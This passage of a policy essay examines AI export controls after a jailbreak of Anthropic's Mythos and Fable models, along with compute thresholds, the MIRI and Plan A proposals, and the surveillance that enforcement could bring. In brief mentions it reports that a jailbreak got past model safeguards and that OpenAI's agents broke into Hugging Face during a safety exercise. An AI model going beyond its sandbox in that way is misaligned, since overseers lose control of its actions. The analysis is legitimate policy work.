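Officials also had reasons for concern besides the jailbreak. Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without safeguards. According to Herrera and Nolan, the company had also added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had already approved, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a worry that a Chinese group had already gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear how the White House had learned of this. Anthropic said officials never raised it with the company.

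Whether Congress had given Lutnick the power to issue the order is a separate question. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export. It also notes that a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order.

### Did the order help?

Suitability is easy to satisfy, because almost any restriction achieves something. Spies could not use Fable while it was unavailable to everyone. But the order would help only to the extent that attackers could not do the same things with another model.

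When Anthropic tested this, several weaker models found the same software flaws that Fable had found for Amazon. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight other models tested could do that too, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Dozens of security experts made a similar argument in an open letter. One of them, Joshua Saxe, told Reuters that Mythos was almost certainly the best model for finding bugs but only an incremental advance on models already available (*Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models*).

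Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The government could reasonably reply that the flaws Amazon happened to find mattered less than what someone might do next with the same trick or a better one. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials told Fox Business the workaround had opened up Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic denied this, but it expected someone to eventually find a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of abilities. If that expectation was right, withdrawing Fable removed a real danger, though perhaps a small one.

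It is harder to see how withdrawing Mythos 5 helped. The jailbreak got past safeguards that Mythos mostly lacked, and its users were mainly looking for flaws to repair. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that its removal weakened the cyber defences of American allies. A measure meant to protect computer systems from attack is less suitable if it also stops people from fixing them. The concern about the approved list could justify removing a suspect company, and Anthropic says it did this quickly when the government asked. But that concern was a poor reason to remove everyone.

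### Pausing research

Suitability is harder to judge when a state restricts research instead of a finished product. Suppose AI models help two American companies find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret, and that a security agency asks both to pause the work.

Whether the pause would help depends on how soon somebody else makes the same discoveries. Suppose researchers elsewhere would find a given weakness a year later. During that year, fewer attackers would know about it, but fewer people would be working on a replacement, so the pause would end up helping the other researchers once they found it.

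Keeping a finding secret is therefore more suitable than stopping research. Secrecy about a weakness protects people while engineers repair it, and the secrecy can end when they have finished. A general pause leaves the weakness in place for someone else to find. The agency could reply that new attacks may come faster than anyone can repair old systems, in which case even a few months would be valuable. That would be a good argument for a short pause tied to a repair schedule, but only a weak argument for a pause with no end date.

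### Were there narrower measures?

Necessity is where the June order looks weakest, since there were several less restrictive measures to consider.

The government could have left Mythos with its vetted users. A few weeks earlier it had approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and on 26 June it restored access to about a hundred in the United States. Even if officials needed time to recheck the list after the trouble over the South Korean company, they could have suspended only the doubtful organisations and let the rest keep using the model.

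They could also have restricted access by country. One of the regulations Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for his worry but no precedent for a licence requirement on that ground covering every foreigner in the world. A Russian officer could easily get around a country restriction by opening an account through a company in another country, but he could also get around the order by using a company in Delaware, because the order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans.

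Officials could also have given Anthropic time. With a week's notice, the company might have found a way to check nationality, and Americans could have kept using the model. Officials don't deserve all the blame for the worldwide shutdown, since their order did not demand one. But they demanded something the company could not do that evening, and they could have learned this by asking.

The most obvious narrower measure was to repair the safeguards, which is how the episode ended. The two sides disagree about whether the government tried this first. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and he refused. Officials called the order a last resort after hours of talks. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that on the first call it was given 90 minutes to take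 Fable down and no details of the problem. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives both accounts without settling which is right.

The state has a strong defence if Sacks is right that it had tried something milder and failed. Anthropic's account is that the state never really offered the milder option. The fix officials reportedly wanted was safeguards that nobody could bypass, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says that no developer could achieve this in June 2026. A fix that nobody can make is not really a milder alternative, though the government eventually accepted one that was slightly less than perfect.

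A narrower measure must also work at least as well as the one it replaces. The new classifier did not exist on the evening of 12 June, so an official who believed a foreign agency was about to use the jailbreak could not rely on it. A complete suspension of Fable may therefore have been necessary for a few days. That argument weakened every day as Anthropic and the government worked on the repair and learned how serious the problem was. Lutnick's letter set no end date, but an order that lapsed after a week unless officials renewed it with fresh evidence would have dealt with the emergency just as well.

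### Stopping misuse and blocking good use

Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023, in an early version of their work on AI misuse, that nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses of a model also stops some good ones. They called this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. For example, OpenAI's image generator at the time would not draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

One proposed test multiplies two ratios. The value ratio divides the total harm from misuse by the total benefit from good use. The targetedness ratio measures how much more a restriction reduces misuse than good use. If the product is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the benefit it destroys.

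As an invented example, suppose that in one month attackers would do $10 million of damage with a model and everyone else would gain $1 billion from it. The value ratio is 0.01. A shutdown stops all the damage and all the good use, so its targetedness is 1 and the product is 0.01. A filter that stops 90 per cent of the damage and 0.5 per cent of the good use has a targetedness of 180, so the product is 1.8. It prevents $9 million of damage and costs users $5 million.

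A government that feared a major attack on the banks would estimate much higher damage. If it expected $2 billion, even the shutdown would do more good than harm. But the filter would prevent $1.8 billion of that damage for $5 million, and the shutdown would cost users another $995 million to prevent the remaining $200 million. The shutdown is the better choice only if the expected damage is above roughly $10 billion, or if there is no filter yet. These figures should count only what the newest model adds, because both honest users and attackers can fall back on an older one.

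Anderljung and colleagues still thought restrictions on access were warranted when later measures, such as punishment, would not be enough, the harm could be great, and the restriction could be well targeted. American courts can rarely punish foreign intelligence services, and the harm those services could do is great. The June order was not well targeted, but the classifier that replaced it came much closer.

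### Weighing the order

If the necessity step rules out much of the order, the balance matters mainly for the first days of Fable's suspension. A successful attack by a foreign intelligence service would be serious, so it scores 4. On 12 June the evidence was a report from a company that both sides trusted, so it seems fair to call the danger plausible, which scores ½. The burden on Dewi, who had to use last month's model for a while, was light and scores 1. The result is 1 ÷ (4 × ½), or ½, so the suspension passes.

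A hospital security team that had relied on either model to find flaws bore at least a moderate burden, which makes its score level. If Anthropic's tests reduced the evidence to "not evidently false", the team's score becomes 2, so the order fails, and Dewi's becomes 1. Someone who distrusts the company's tests would keep the earlier scores.

The formula does not include the number of people in Dewi's position. Borowski describes an extended version that adds together several competing interests, but it adds kinds of interest, not people, so the burden on hundreds of millions of subscribers could still count as one light burden. Leaving out numbers is a good safeguard when a majority wants to silence a preacher, but it is less attractive when the restriction falls on many people, whose number a cost-benefit analysis would include.

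Anthropic's statement of 12 June accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Officials had no such process in June, but they did have export controls. Mayer Brown reads the order as the use of an available tool, which would not rule out a better-suited one later. Two weeks afterwards, OpenAI released its next models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. This kind of staged release delays access for most customers but doesn't remove models they already rely on.

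The narrower measure still burdened users. Anthropic acknowledged that its new classifier would block harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints from users that basic biology questions were blocked too. If Dewi asks Fable to debug a script for her load calculations, the classifier may now send the request to an older model. She would then get a slightly worse answer and a notice explaining why, which is much easier to justify to her than losing the model altogether.

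## Rules that cover more people than they need to

Anthropic cut off every Fable user in June 2026 because it could not quickly tell which of them were foreigners. Legislators drafting a permanent rule have more time but face a similar problem, because they want to restrict dangerous AI projects and officials cannot observe danger directly. Officials can observe chips, company accounts and training records, so legislators write rules about those.

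### Why rules use proxies

Frederick Schauer, an American legal philosopher, analysed such rules in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). In one example, a restaurant owner puts up a "No dogs allowed" sign after a dog runs around, barks and takes food from customers. She wants to spare customers annoyance. The sign is over-inclusive because it keeps out quiet dogs, and under-inclusive because it lets in a man who shouts into his phone. "Dog" is a proxy, something easy to check that stands in for what the owner cares about.

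A sign that said "No annoying behaviour" would fit the restaurant owner's purpose better, but her staff would have to argue at every table about what counts as annoying. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on technology law that draws on Schauer, makes the same point about speed limits, which are easier to apply than an instruction to drive safely.

An AI law that forbids dangerous abilities directly, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, has two problems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They would prefer to limit capabilities but settle for limiting compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that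 a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings it under regulation. The precursor clause in the Sanders bill has both problems.

Each of the usual proxies errs in both directions.

| What the rule measures | Harmless people it may cover | Dangerous people it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in one place | A university laboratory that models the climate | A group that spreads its training over many small sites |
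| Operations used in training | A hospital that trains a large model to read scans | The maker of a small model that reasons for longer before it answers |
| Annual spending | A rich company whose models are weak | A thief who pays nothing for stolen weights |
| Type of developer | A careful company | A reckless amateur |

### The assault-weapons ban

In 1994 Congress banned new "semiautomatic assault weapons" for ten years. Many hunting rifles are also semiautomatic, meaning they fire once for each pull of the trigger, and Congress did not want to ban those. So the law banned some models by name and defined the rest by their features. A rifle with a detachable magazine counted as an assault weapon if it had at least two of these five features: a folding stock, a protruding pistol grip, a bayonet mount, a flash suppressor and a grenade launcher.

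After the 1994 federal assault weapons ban, manufacturers removed a feature or two and went on selling very similar rifles. A rifle without a bayonet mount is about as deadly as one with it, so the law inconvenienced collectors and did little to stop murderers. Its ten-round limit on new magazines was better suited to saving lives, since people can escape while a gunman reloads, but owners could keep and sell the millions of larger magazines they already had. In a 2004 report, the criminologist Christopher Koper and colleagues wrote that, according to most studies, criminals had used assault weapons in only about 2 per cent of gun crimes before the ban. They expected renewing the ban to have a small effect at best. Congress let it expire that year.

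Unlike the bayonet mount, which was a poor proxy from the start, some proxies work well at first and get worse as technology changes. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes how the Soviet Union then built a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing an orbit, which the treaty did not forbid. Training compute could also become a bad proxy over time. For years, models trained with more operations were generally more capable, but developers keep finding other ways to improve models.

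### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Under their draft, which they published in November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that agreed to these limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
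- Anyone who wants to use more than 10²² operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, must be in a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The limit on chips makes it hard to evade the limit on training. At full speed, 16 H100s would take a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

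The cap on new models is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders bill and a hundredth of New York's. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the cap. Scher and colleagues set it low because they expect later models to do more with the same compute.

The draft also treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A hospital that trained a scan-reading model above the limits without permission would therefore be presumed to be attempting this. The coalition's technical body could grant exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and safety evaluations, even above 10²⁴ operations, but the hospital would have to ask before training.

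Marta would do better under the MIRI draft than under the Sanders bill, which would stop her because of how much compute the original developer used. The MIRI draft counts the compute she adds. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text. If she trains a model with 100 billion weights on 100 million fragments, she uses about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1 per cent of the amount that needs approval.

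Her hardware might be a problem, though. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement says 16 H100s is about the size of a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. If her university's cluster were slightly larger, it might have to move to a monitored data centre, and she would have to reach it over a network. She would then lose her simplest safeguard, which is keeping her machines offline.

Owen could keep adapting existing models within the limits. His clinics would keep the models they have, but there would be no new, much larger models for him to build on. Any job above 10²² operations would require inspectors from two governments to come to Oregon, which would probably be impractical for a twelve-person company.

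Dewi could keep her present service, because monitored data centres would be allowed to keep running old models. She might wait decades for a much better one, but her American competitors would wait just as long, so she would not fall behind them. Indonesia would have little say, since only the United States and China would sit on the executive council at first. If Indonesia refused to join, the members would try to keep AI chips out of the country.

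### When training gets cheaper

A fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations five years from now would match one that takes more than 10²⁶ today. The limit would still restrict everyone it covers, but developers could comply with it and still build the models it was meant to prevent.

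Governments could lower the limits to keep up with efficiency gains. After three years, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about half of one H100. MIRI says an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the limit would fall to the capacity of an ordinary PC in about three and a half to five years. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, this would take two to three years. A rule that first covered a few hundred organisations would then also cover individuals, including students and people who play video games.

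Scher and colleagues accept this objection. They think monitoring home computers would be wrong and are not sure it would be possible. So they would also restrict research that makes training much cheaper, makes general-purpose models much more capable, or improves AI chips. An international body would classify each kind of restricted research as controlled or banned, and member states would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching the banned kind. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

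The research ban therefore protects people with home computers by placing a burden on scientists. It would affect far fewer people, since Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to do this research, but each of them would lose more. Forbidding a scientist to publish an idea takes away part of her freedom of inquiry and expression. That is a much weightier liberty than being able to buy a seventeenth chip, and someone denied the chip can probably rent time on a monitored one.

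The ban would also cover useful discoveries, because a method that helps a terrorist train a model cheaply would help a small hospital too. It probably wouldn't cover Marta's studies of deception. But if she found a training method that made models both more honest and more capable, she might have to hand it to the authorities instead of publishing it.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of American forecasters, sets out a plan with nearly the opposite policy on research. Under the proposal, called Plan A, the United States and China would agree to slow AI down and delay superintelligence until about 2040, without setting a permanent cap. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, the two countries would jointly raise a ceiling on AI capability and pause in the mid-2030s, when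 models were about as capable as the most brilliant people.

Alexander describes the controls on hardware in another essay, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips, and any data centre that trained models would publish basic facts such as the size of its training runs. Phones and laptops would stay outside the rules for now, since training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all those in the world. If production of consumer devices were on course to roughly double, governments might cap it or require the devices to use chips that cannot train AI.

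He compares this with American controls on Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug. Factories and pharmacies have to register and allow inspections, yet a month's supply costs $14. Patients sometimes miss a prescription because of paperwork problems. He guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few per cent. The comparison works well for registration, because people who register can still buy the chips. It does not help justify the plan's ban on new open-weight models, because no equivalent of a prescription would let an honest person have one.

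Under Plan A, the two governments would stop large companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Nobody would try to track down the old ones. Companies would instead have to publish their research, so that anyone with enough compute could build a comparable model. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* defends publishing research instead of weights on the grounds that removing the refusals from a finished model takes far less compute than training a new model without them. It also predicts that companies will invent fewer new algorithms if they have to give them away, and counts this as an advantage because nobody can take back an algorithm once people know it.

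A critic in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that open research might spread an algorithm so efficient that limits on chips no longer mattered. He would restrict what researchers may publish, as MIRI would. One of the plan's authors replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Both objections are probably right, because secrecy would keep people like Marta from checking a company's claims and openness would help a hidden project as much as it helped her.

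Open research is a poor substitute for open weights for Owen. Alexander suggests that a leading model might cost $10 billion to train by 2030, and Owen could not afford that even if the methods were published. Marta also needs weights, because she studies finished models. A reader of the authors' response made a similar point, saying that researchers have more techniques for examining a model's weights than for learning about it from its code and training data.

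Businesses have the same interest as Owen's clinics, on a larger scale. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that 77 companies and organisations signed a letter asking Washington to avoid broad or premature restrictions on open-weight models. The letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, says open weights let customers control their own data and avoid dependence on a single supplier. Some signatories stand to make money from open weights, but their point about dependence still applies to a rural clinic.

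Alexander suggests that the ban may do no harm, since companies might not give away models that cost $10 billion. But in that case it would not protect anyone either. It matters only if somebody would otherwise have published a model, and then Owen loses something. Replying to the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of the plan's authors wrote that Plan A would still work without the ban, which makes the ban hard to defend as necessary. A requirement to test models before publishing them, and to withhold those that could help with a biological weapon, would deal with much of the danger without affecting Owen's medical models.

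Alexander worries that a government might adopt the ban but drop the duty to publish research, which would leave Owen without either the weights or the methods for training a model.

Dewi would gain the most from Plan A. New models would be available worldwide, and other countries would receive data centres and a share of the wealth from AI if they followed the rules. But these countries would have almost no vote, so Dewi would be relying on two foreign governments to keep their promises.

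### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the largest developers and mostly stop trying to define dangerous models. Their example is a law that covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier.

Their main example of the problem with compute thresholds is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It did better than many larger models at mathematics and programming because it spent longer reasoning before it answered. A California bill from that year would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would almost certainly have missed o1-mini.

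Operations are also hard to count. Regulators would have to decide whether to include failed training runs, and whether to include the compute a company uses when one model writes training material for another. Companies have a reason to prefer whichever answer keeps them below the threshold. They could also try to get around a spending limit by splitting into smaller firms, but courts already know how to treat firms under common control as one, and with so few developers at the frontier, an attempt would be easy to notice.

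Regulators could also deal with risks that do not come from any single model, such as weak security or an employee who sabotages safety systems. The duties could range from publishing information to constant inspection like that at nuclear power stations.

Marta and Owen would have no duties under such a law, and Dewi would notice it only if her provider raised its prices or released models later. Of the three designs, this one covers the fewest harmless people, but it also misses dangerous ones. A company that spent $900 million would not be covered, nor would anyone who downloaded or stole a powerful model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, and that they have no very good answer to this. They say that strict rules on possession and use might then be warranted, but would seriously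 threaten personal liberty.

Cheaper training is also a problem for spending thresholds, which work while only rich companies can build dangerous models. If a firm of Owen's size could build one, legislators would have to lower the threshold to cover it or accept that the law would miss much of the danger.

### Exemptions

Legislators can keep a broad rule but exempt some of the harmless people it would otherwise cover. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to models developed solely for scientific research, or to most research and testing done before a product reaches the market.

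But accidents also happen during research. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise. The Act does cover testing in "real world conditions", but lawyers could argue about whether that includes a test that was supposed to stay inside a closed environment and did not. The exemption depends on the developer's purpose, and a developer can create risk without meaning any harm. An exemption for small experiments on isolated machines would cover Marta just as well, but not a thousand agents with a route to the internet.

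The Act also exempts developers of free, open-source models from some of its paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. But its preamble excludes developers who make money from the model in other ways, including technical support. Owen gives his models away but earns his living from support contracts, so he might not qualify for the exemption.

Other exemptions cover technology that is already public. American export rules generally do not apply to software published without restriction, so Dewi could probably keep downloading open-weight models even if an export order ended her subscription. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues similarly limit only how much further anyone may train models whose weights are already public, because they think it is not feasible to stop people from using them.

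It makes sense to exempt technology that everybody already has, since controlling it burdens honest people and stops hardly anyone else. But the exemption applies however dangerous the technology is, and it gives developers a reason to publish before a rule takes effect. American gun makers similarly increased production before the 1994 assault weapons ban because weapons they had already made would stay legal.

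### How wide a margin?

Over-inclusion does not always count against a rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares defend it in an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their answer to a reader's objection, *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips* individuals can own, proposes a limit of about eight unmonitored H100s. Their argument is roughly this:

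1. Nobody knows how large a cluster has to be before it is dangerous.
2. If the limit is too low, a few people cannot finish interesting projects.
3. If the limit is too high, everyone dies.
4. Everyone's death is incomparably worse than some unfinished projects.
5. So the limit should be well below any size that might be dangerous.

Engineers reason this way about bridges, which they design to carry far more than the heaviest expected load. The argument is also persuasive for very large clusters, since few people own one. Even with a limit of eight chips, anyone over it would have spent at least $270,000, according to the supplement. But lowering MIRI's limit from 16 chips to eight would put many more university laboratories under monitoring, and the "few people" affected would then include many AI safety researchers.

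The argument doesn't explain why the limit should be eight chips. Step 4 would still be true if we replaced "eight chips" with "one laptop". To decide where to set the limit, we have to ask what each further reduction would achieve and how many more people it would restrict. In this example, which uses invented numbers, extinction would kill 8.3 billion people.

| Reduction in the limit | Chance that it prevents extinction | Expected lives saved | People newly restricted |
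|---|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 chips to 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 million | 500 |
| From 1,000 to 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 83,000 | 5,000 |
| From 100 to 10 | 1 in 10 million | 830 | 50,000 |
| From 10 to 1 | 1 in a billion | 8 | 5 million |

The reductions to 100 chips are easy to justify, because each saves more lives than the number of people it restricts. Going from 100 to ten restricts about 60 people for each life saved, which still seems reasonable if those people can rent monitored chips instead. Going from ten to one restricts about 600,000 people for each life saved, which is very hard to justify.

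The argument for tighter limits stops at a reasonable point only because, as limits tighten, the chance that a further reduction prevents extinction falls much faster than the number of people restricted rises. If we assumed that every reduction had at least a one-in-a-million chance of saving humanity, lowering the limit from ten chips to one would save 8,300 expected lives, and taking away people's computers would begin to look sensible. So anyone who wants a wider margin should give some evidence that the extra activity it covers might be dangerous. Scher and colleagues say that models trained with about 10²² operations have so far appeared harmless, which suggests where to stop. But this applies to the methods of 2025, and better methods could make it out of date.

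Step 2 also leaves out some of the harms of a low limit. Patients may die waiting for treatments that a better model would have helped to find. A low limit may even make extinction more likely. Alexander thinks the greatest danger of slowing AI down too much is that the agreement between the United States and China will collapse and the race will start again. Suppose that going from 100 chips to ten has a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing extinction, but a 1 in a million chance of causing it by wrecking the agreement. The reduction would then cause ten times as many expected deaths as it prevented. If both a high limit and a low one could lead to everyone's death, we can't choose between them based on how terrible that outcome is, and we again have to compare probabilities that nobody knows well.

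A wide margin is easier to justify to the people inside it if officials will narrow it when they learn more. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could immediately tighten a limit for thirty days if waiting would be a security risk, but would have no matching emergency power to relax one. Even if Marta showed that her laboratory's cluster was harmless, she would have to wait for the ordinary procedure, in which either the United States or China could refuse the change.

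## The power that enforcement creates

To stop someone from training an AI model, an enforcer has to find out what they are training and have the authority to make them stop. Critics of strict AI controls worry about what else the enforcer could do with that power. Even a rule that named only five companies would burden everyone if officials enforced it by monitoring how people use AI, or if it left those companies with the only powerful models.

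### Why chips are harder to police than uranium

Supporters of compute limits sometimes compare AI chips with uranium, which governments have controlled for decades without spying on ordinary households. Critics answer that uranium is unusually easy to police. In large quantities it has only two main uses, making bombs and generating electricity, and inspectors can watch the enrichment plants and reactors without needing to know what anyone does with the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and a data centre might use the same chip to forecast the weather and later to train a dangerous model.

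According to these critics, nobody knows how to detect only the dangerous uses and leave everyone else's work private. To prevent those uses, a government would have to look at what people were doing with their chips, or decide in advance who could have any. Either power would be enormous in an economy that ran on AI. Officials could deny computing power to an opposition party or a hostile newspaper, and politicians might use the system to stay in office permanently. The critics think this could be worse than the disaster the controls were supposed to prevent, and more likely at a time when many democracies are weakening.

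Someone can accept all this and still support export controls, or a rule that chip sellers must know who their customers are. Enforcing a cap on the size of training runs also takes less information than enforcing a rule about purposes, because inspectors only have to estimate that size. But a data centre can train models or run them for customers, so inspectors would need some access to the machines to tell which it was doing.

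### Howard on who gets the full model

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) contains an early statement of the worry about companies. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, was responding to a proposal for safety standards and possibly licences for frontier models. Many of the people who wrote the proposal had ties to OpenAI or Google.

Howard argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can for a pen. A regulator who insisted on that guarantee would therefore let the public use only a restricted service, while the full model stayed inside a few companies. Their employees could retrain it, study its weights and use it to build a better one. Other people who wanted that power would try to steal the weights or get jobs at those companies. The board that granted licences might become the most powerful group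 in the world, and the companies would have a strong reason to try to capture it.

Parts of the essay have aged badly. Howard thought developing a model could not be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. That distinction no longer offers much reassurance, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise. He also cited an estimate that the chance of transformative AI by 2043 was below 1 per cent, which now looks far too low. He expected people to evade compute limits by linking their home computers, which would mean that enforcement required surveillance of personal machines. But by July 2026, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised training run had reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips.

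His main point still holds. Dewi gets the model her provider chooses to sell, and the provider's staff may already be using a better one. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns that a company in this position can start to see itself as governing the technology. He writes that "good intentions are not a governance system," though he accepts that many of the people who lead these companies are thoughtful.

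This gap, though, arose mostly from training costs, not from licences, and a well-designed rule could narrow it. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would have governments limit how far companies' internal models can get ahead of the ones they sell.

### Xanax and cocaine

Scott Alexander's reply to the surveillance objection distinguishes the direct harms of a restriction from the indirect ones. The direct harm of a cocaine ban is that people who enjoy cocaine can't get it. The indirect harms include police raids without warning, searches of pedestrians and the rise of the Mexican cartels. Alexander thinks the direct harm of Plan A's chip rules would be slightly more expensive chips. He concludes that people who predict a dystopia must mean the indirect harms, and asks why these should be worse for inspections of chip factories than for inspections of other factories.

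His comparison with Xanax and other controlled medicines also applies to these indirect harms. American pharmacists record each sale in a statewide database that doctors can consult, yet most people who don't make Xanax hardly notice the rules, and nobody thinks they turned the country into a police state. Chip factories should be easier to regulate, since there are fewer of them and they belong to bigger companies.

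The United States restricts both Xanax and cocaine, but controlling cocaine does much more indirect harm. Part of the reason must be that most patients who need Xanax can get it legally, while people who want cocaine have to buy it from criminals. If that is right, chip rules will resemble the rules on Xanax as long as honest people can get the computing power they want. If the limit fell far enough to cover home computers, the rules would be more like the ban on cocaine. They would create a black market and give the police a reason to search people's houses.

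The comparison also leaves out how much AI records reveal. A pharmacy database shows that a patient takes Xanax, while a year of Dewi's conversations with a chatbot might show what she thinks of her employer, her marriage and her government.

Alexander replies that such surveillance already exists. In January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to check their customers' identities as a bank would, and he saw none of Plan A's critics object. In February a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided not to. These examples show that some critics are inconsistent, but someone who dislikes the existing surveillance has a reason to oppose more of it.

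He concedes that Plan A's ban on new open-weight models would be a loss of freedom. He argues that it would not require surveillance, because governments would enforce it against the few companies able to train such models and would not search anyone's computer.

### What the monitors could read

The ban might still make surveillance easier. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that under Plan A nearly everyone would run new models in data centres where governments could tap and read the traffic. Plan A does provide for zero data retention, meaning that companies keep no record of what customers ask. But full protection would cover computing power equal to at most 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, and only for weaker models. The equivalent of another 100 million chips could have partial protection, and up to 100 billion would have none. If the world reached all three limits, about one-millionth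 of its computing power would be fully private.

The critic also complains that nobody would enforce even this much privacy. Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop the United States and China from cheating each other, but none to stop both from reading their users' conversations. The writer Ramez Naam, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, accepts that the plan's intentions are anti-authoritarian. But he says its proposals violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free expression and forbid unreasonable searches.

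Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, and that Plan A would still work if a much larger share of AI use were private. Another reader pointed out that the American government can already obtain conversations from AI companies. It can, but it normally has to demand particular records and give a reason. A permanent tap would remove that step, and the company might never know what officials had read.

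If one of Owen's clinics runs an open-weight model on its own computer, it can use the model on patients' records without trusting a company or a government not to look at them. Under Plan A, the clinic could keep its old model, but it would have to give up some privacy to get a much better one. Widespread private use also protects the people who need it most. If only dissidents ran their own models, running one would attract suspicion, as using encryption would if nobody else did.

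### Spreading the power around

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks Plan A's supporters worry too much about companies and too little about governments. He points out that states enabled more of history's horrors than businesses did. In his view, Plan A's inspectors would be good at catching a country that broke the deal but would do little to stop a government from abusing its new powers.

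In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project answers that the president already has most of these powers. He can use the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct private industry, or block a model with export controls. But these powers take effort to use. The June order on Anthropic's models provoked an open letter from security experts and a lawsuit from a customer. A president who could halt a data centre by remote control might face such opposition only afterwards.

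Plan A's supporters also think power will become concentrated if governments do nothing. One company may win the race to superintelligence, and then that company, or the government that controls it, could dominate everyone else. They propose several measures to prevent this:

- Companies publish their algorithms, so that rivals can catch up.
- All companies work under the same ceiling on capability, so that the leader cannot pull away.
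- Other countries receive a share of the world's computing power when they join the agreement.
- The United States and China can each halt the chips in the data centres, so that neither depends on the other's promises.

One forecast is that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. Publishing the training code would help outsiders check whether a company had secretly trained its model to favour its owner.

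Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, distinguished two kinds of pause button. One lets a government switch off its enemies' computing power and keep its own, while the other shuts down everyone's, including that of whoever presses it. Plan A tries to provide the second kind, which would be much less useful to a would-be dictator, though a country that relied less on AI than its rivals might still gain from pressing it.

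A sceptic replied to Kokotajlo that every plan of this sort has a nearly identical version in which the people who carry it out keep more power. Washington and Beijing would both prefer Plan A without the privacy rules, so why would they agree to include them? Some safeguards are probably more robust than others because breaches are easier to notice. Rival companies would notice within weeks if a government stopped companies from publishing their research, but perhaps nobody would notice if it began to read people's conversations.

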